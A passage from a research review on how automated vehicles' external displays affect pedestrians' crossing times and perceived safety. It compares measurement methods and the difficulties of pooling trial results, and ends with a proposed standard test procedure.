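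The feel-safe percentage also depends on when measurement ends. The 2019 study's measuring period included the 3.5 seconds the car stood still. If measurement had ended when the car stopped, the same 0.8 seconds would have counted as about 16 percentage points, provided none of it fell during the standstill. If the car had stood still for ten seconds, it would have counted as about five points. Percentages from trials with different measuring periods can therefore be compared only after conversion to seconds, and even then they show only how long participants pressed a button.

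Converting to seconds is still useful within one experiment. In the 2019 experiment, the earliest displays changed about 2.4 seconds before the latest ones and produced about 0.8 seconds more button time, so each extra second of notice added about a third of a second of feeling safe.

### How researchers recorded perceived safety

Researchers have recorded perceived safety in three main ways:

- **During the approach.** In the 2019 headset experiment, the online video experiment and the Darmstadt trial, participants held down a button or key while they felt safe to cross. This shows when the feeling changes, but not how strong it is.
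- **After each encounter.** In the Turin trial and the Leeds simulator, participants gave a rating after each crossing or crossing decision. This shows how strong the feeling was, in a single number for the whole encounter.
- **Once, at the end.** In the Munich campus trial, participants rated each display after all 12 encounters and gave no rating for the car without one.

A button press and a rating given afterwards can contradict each other, because people give the rating knowing how the encounter ended. At the first failure in Leeds, about a third of participants walked out in front of a car that did not stop, and the group then rated the risk at almost 9 out of 10. If those who walked out had been holding a button, it would probably have recorded that they felt safe. Conversely, when a car stops as expected, relief may raise the safety rating of an approach that felt uncertain.

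The wording of the safety questions also varies. *Go Ahead, Please!* asked people how far they agreed that they "felt very confident interacting with" each display, and counted their answers as perceived safety. Participants in Alcalá rated their confidence that the car would stop, and those in Portugal rated how comfortable they felt.

Ratings may also come from people who had no basis for an opinion. Kaß and colleagues point out that in some early studies, participants who had not noticed the display were still asked to rate the encounter, while in others, participants rated a display only after a thorough explanation. The campus trial had both problems, because more than half of participants missed the signal lamp and all gave their ratings after an explanation.

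The next table shows two possible ways to put the ratings on a common scale. One divides the gain from a display by the length of the original scale, and the other divides it by the distance between the rating without a display and the top of that scale.

| Trial | Scale | Without a display | With a display | Gain as share of scale | Gain as share of the room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colley and colleagues, 2026 | −3 to +3 | 0.64 | 1.62 | 16% | 42% |
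| Wilbrink and Oehl, 2026, light band, both vehicles yielding | 1 to 7 | 4.40 | 5.25 | 14% | 33% |
| Lau and colleagues, 2024, pulsing band, during the crossing | 1 to 7 | 5.21 | 6.01 | 13% | 45% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025, fixed text, yielding car | 0 to 10 | 6.44 | 7.47 | 10% | 29% |
| Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2022, light band | 1 to 4 | 3.30 | 3.44 | 5% | 20% |
| Horn and colleagues, 2023, yielding band, 20 m | 1 to 10 | 9.21 | 9.33 | 1% | 15% |

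The largest gain in perceived safety is more than ten times the smallest as a share of the full scale, but about three times the smallest as a share of the distance between the no-display rating and the top of the scale. Part of the disagreement between trials therefore comes from how safe people already felt without a display.

But neither conversion makes the ratings equivalent. A step from 9 to 10 may not mean the same as a step from 4 to 5, and the table still combines answers to different questions. The 15% gain in Turin was also not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

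### Physiological measures

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by measuring bodily responses while the car approaches. Wang, Tran and Tomitsch, in *Physiological Measurements in Automated Vehicle-Pedestrian Research*, searched for such work in May 2024 and found only nine studies. Six tracked eye movements, two recorded brain activity with EEG, and one measured skin conductance and heart rate. Seven were done in laboratories, where participants move less and sensors work better. The two field studies used eye-tracking glasses.

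Each team had to decide what its measurements meant. Jayaraman and colleagues treated the time pedestrians spent looking at an approaching automated vehicle as a sign of trust, and this time correlated strongly with the trust people reported. Park and Kim used EEG to judge whether people felt positively or negatively about different street layouts. Chang and colleagues used skin conductance and heart rate to measure how often a car's gestures stimulated pedestrians. Wang and colleagues see these measures as a way to check what people report and to follow their reactions without interrupting them.

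Neither skin conductance nor looking time measures perceived safety directly. Skin conductance rises with excitement as well as fear, so a second measure is needed to tell which one a pedestrian felt. Looking time is just as ambiguous, because people may have looked longer at the virtual car in Alcalá out of curiosity or because they found its movement hard to judge.

Eye tracking is more useful for studying attention, as in Ye and colleagues' two-lane experiment. The devices may also change how people feel and behave, and Wang and colleagues ask researchers to study that systematically.

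### What the reviews concluded

In 2019, Rouchitsas and Alm compared 20 experiments, of which five used physical prototypes, eight used videos or pictures on screens and seven used virtual reality. They called the virtual reality evidence for displays unanimous but found the prototype evidence unclear. They suggest the findings differed partly because people in real traffic worry about their safety, and partly because the prototype studies relied mainly on ratings, while the laboratory studies mostly measured reaction times or errors.

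The second explanation does not fit their own evidence well. The prototype study that timed decisions, Clamann's, found no effect, but some of the ratings favoured displays. In a 2017 master's thesis by Costa, which they also describe, passers-by were more confident about crossing when a car carried a "Please go" sign and more hesitant when the sign read "Stop".

The unanimity also depends on what counts as a favourable result. Rouchitsas and Alm count a virtual reality study as favourable if the display improved crossing decisions, perceived safety, acceptance or the overall experience. In an experiment by Deb and colleagues (2018), people felt safer with every display than with none, but they took longer to cross with a horn sound than with no display. A review of crossing times alone would have counted the horn result as evidence against displays.

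Since 2019, the divide between virtual and real trials has become less clear. Displays on real vehicles led pedestrians to set off about a second sooner on the Braunschweig track and the Munich campus, while the light band in the 2024 Leeds headset experiment did not help. The Alcalá comparison suggests that virtual reality may still exaggerate the benefit, but whether a trial is virtual or real does not by itself predict the result.

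A scoping review of 27 studies, published in 2025, reached a broader conclusion. Its author included only headset, CAVE and field experiments from 2019 onwards and concluded that almost any display leads to quicker crossing decisions than none. Several of the studies in the review do not support this:

- In the 2020 trial by Faas and colleagues, people did not set off significantly sooner with a display.
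- In Alcalá, the display did not bring crossings forward when the car braked late, as the review itself notes.
- In the 2024 Leeds experiment, the light band had no significant benefit.
- In Munich, the review counts the detection band as shortening crossing initiation time, but its gain of 0.59 seconds was not significant.

The author also concludes that people react quickly to slow-pulsing light bands and flashing headlights. That is doubtful for the light band, since people in the Leeds simulator started crossing about a second later with the band than with the headlights.

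These results don't prove that displays had no effect. Average times in Munich and in the trial by Faas and colleagues were shorter with every display than without one, the same direction of effect the review describes. Pooling several small trials is the usual way to find out whether a small gain is real.

### Can the results be pooled?

There appears to be no published pooled estimate of how much displays shorten crossing initiation time or raise perceived safety. Tran and colleagues considered pooling results in a meta-analysis for their 2026 review of 620 publications. They decided it was not feasible because researchers use the same label for different measures, settings range from virtual reality to public roads, and many papers omit effect sizes or report only qualitative findings. They argue that combining such results would introduce bias.

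One overview compared the conclusions of 55 review and taxonomy papers instead of pooling their results. This avoids mixing incompatible numbers, but it can count the same evidence more than once. For example, the overview reports broad agreement that vehicles with displays make interactions more efficient and safer, citing Rouchitsas and Alm's review of 20 experiments. The 2019 headset experiment appears both in that review and in the scoping review of 27 studies, so agreement between reviews is weaker evidence than agreement between independent trials.

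Analysts usually make different measures comparable by dividing each gain by a standard deviation, which removes the units. The result depends on which standard deviation they choose. In the 2019 headset experiment, feel-safe percentages had a standard deviation of about 13 points across people, so the gain of 9.6 points is 0.73 standard deviations. But each person's percentages with and without a display were closely correlated, so the gain itself had a standard deviation of only about 7 points, and dividing by this figure gives 1.3 standard deviations.

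Both methods give about 0.9 for the Munich campus trial, which therefore has the larger effect by one method and the smaller effect by the other. Analysts can apply either method consistently only if each paper reports the correlation or enough information to calculate it.

Partial eta squared is no better as a common unit. It was .65 for the display in the Braunschweig trial and .23 in Munich, although the yielding band saved about 0.9 to 1 second in both. In Braunschweig, Lau and colleagues told people to cross promptly, which probably made their times more uniform, so the display explained a larger share of the variation than on the Munich campus, where people had no such instruction.

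A narrower analysis might work if it included only trials of light bands on yielding vehicles, used only the difference in seconds with and without the band, and left out trials whose clock started when the pedestrian looked at the car. The gains would range from 0.2 seconds in the Leeds simulator to half a second in Almeida and colleagues' trial and 1.2 seconds in the Braunschweig headset experiment. The analysis would also have to include trials that found no significant effect. If the papers that didn't report averages were the ones with unclear results, pooling the remaining trials would overstate the benefit.

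Even with a sound average of these gains, say 0.7 seconds, a carmaker could not predict whether to expect 0.2 or 1.2 seconds on a particular street. That prediction would require relating the gain to the braking, the onset, the explanation and the task. There are fewer than ten suitable trials, and they differ in all four at once, so the analysis could not separate their effects.

### A standard test

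Rouchitsas and Alm called for standard procedures in 2019, and a few months later Kaß and colleagues, from the Würzburg Institute for Traffic Sciences and BMW, proposed one. Kaß's team first had to decide which situations to test. An earlier classification of traffic situations by Fuest and colleagues allowed 373,248 combinations and gave no instructions for choosing among them.

Kaß and colleagues define a relevant situation as one in which an automated vehicle and another road user are about to occupy the same space, so at least one of them has to adapt. They leave out turning, lane changes and reversing because ordinary lamps already signal these. In the remaining situations, the vehicle may keep its speed, accelerate, slow down, stand still or set off, and the other road user may come from the front, cross from the side or merge in front of it. A pedestrian crossing the road is one of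 several cases, which also include vehicles that do not yield. Many trials left those vehicles out.

Kaß and colleagues' procedure requires a display to be effective, efficient and satisfying. They vary the order of the test blocks between participants and ask whether participants noticed the signals and what they thought the signals meant. They measure satisfaction by asking whether participants are satisfied with the signals, think interacting with the system is a wise idea, would use the signals, and would prefer vehicles with or without them. None of these four questions covers perceived safety, so a team interested in it would have to add one.

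Some of the simplifications would limit how widely the results apply. Kaß and colleagues test only situations in which nobody clearly has right of way, so that the display alone influences the encounter. That makes displays easier to compare, but it excludes zebra crossings like those in Alcalá and Nottingham. Kaß and colleagues also leave out bad visibility and assume that a display works equally well at an intersection, in a car park or on an open road. Results from car parks and roads are very different, which is a reason to test that assumption before building it into a standard.

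Researchers could solve much of the timing problem by publishing the vehicle's position and speed at every moment, along with when the display changed and when each pedestrian moved. Anyone could then recalculate the crossing times from a common starting event. Tran and colleagues also ask for clearer reporting of scenarios, vehicles and participants, so that others can repeat experiments and pool the results. In 2021, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) registered a project on methods for evaluating how road users respond to automated vehicles' signals. Tran and colleagues' 2026 review still lists the project as registered.
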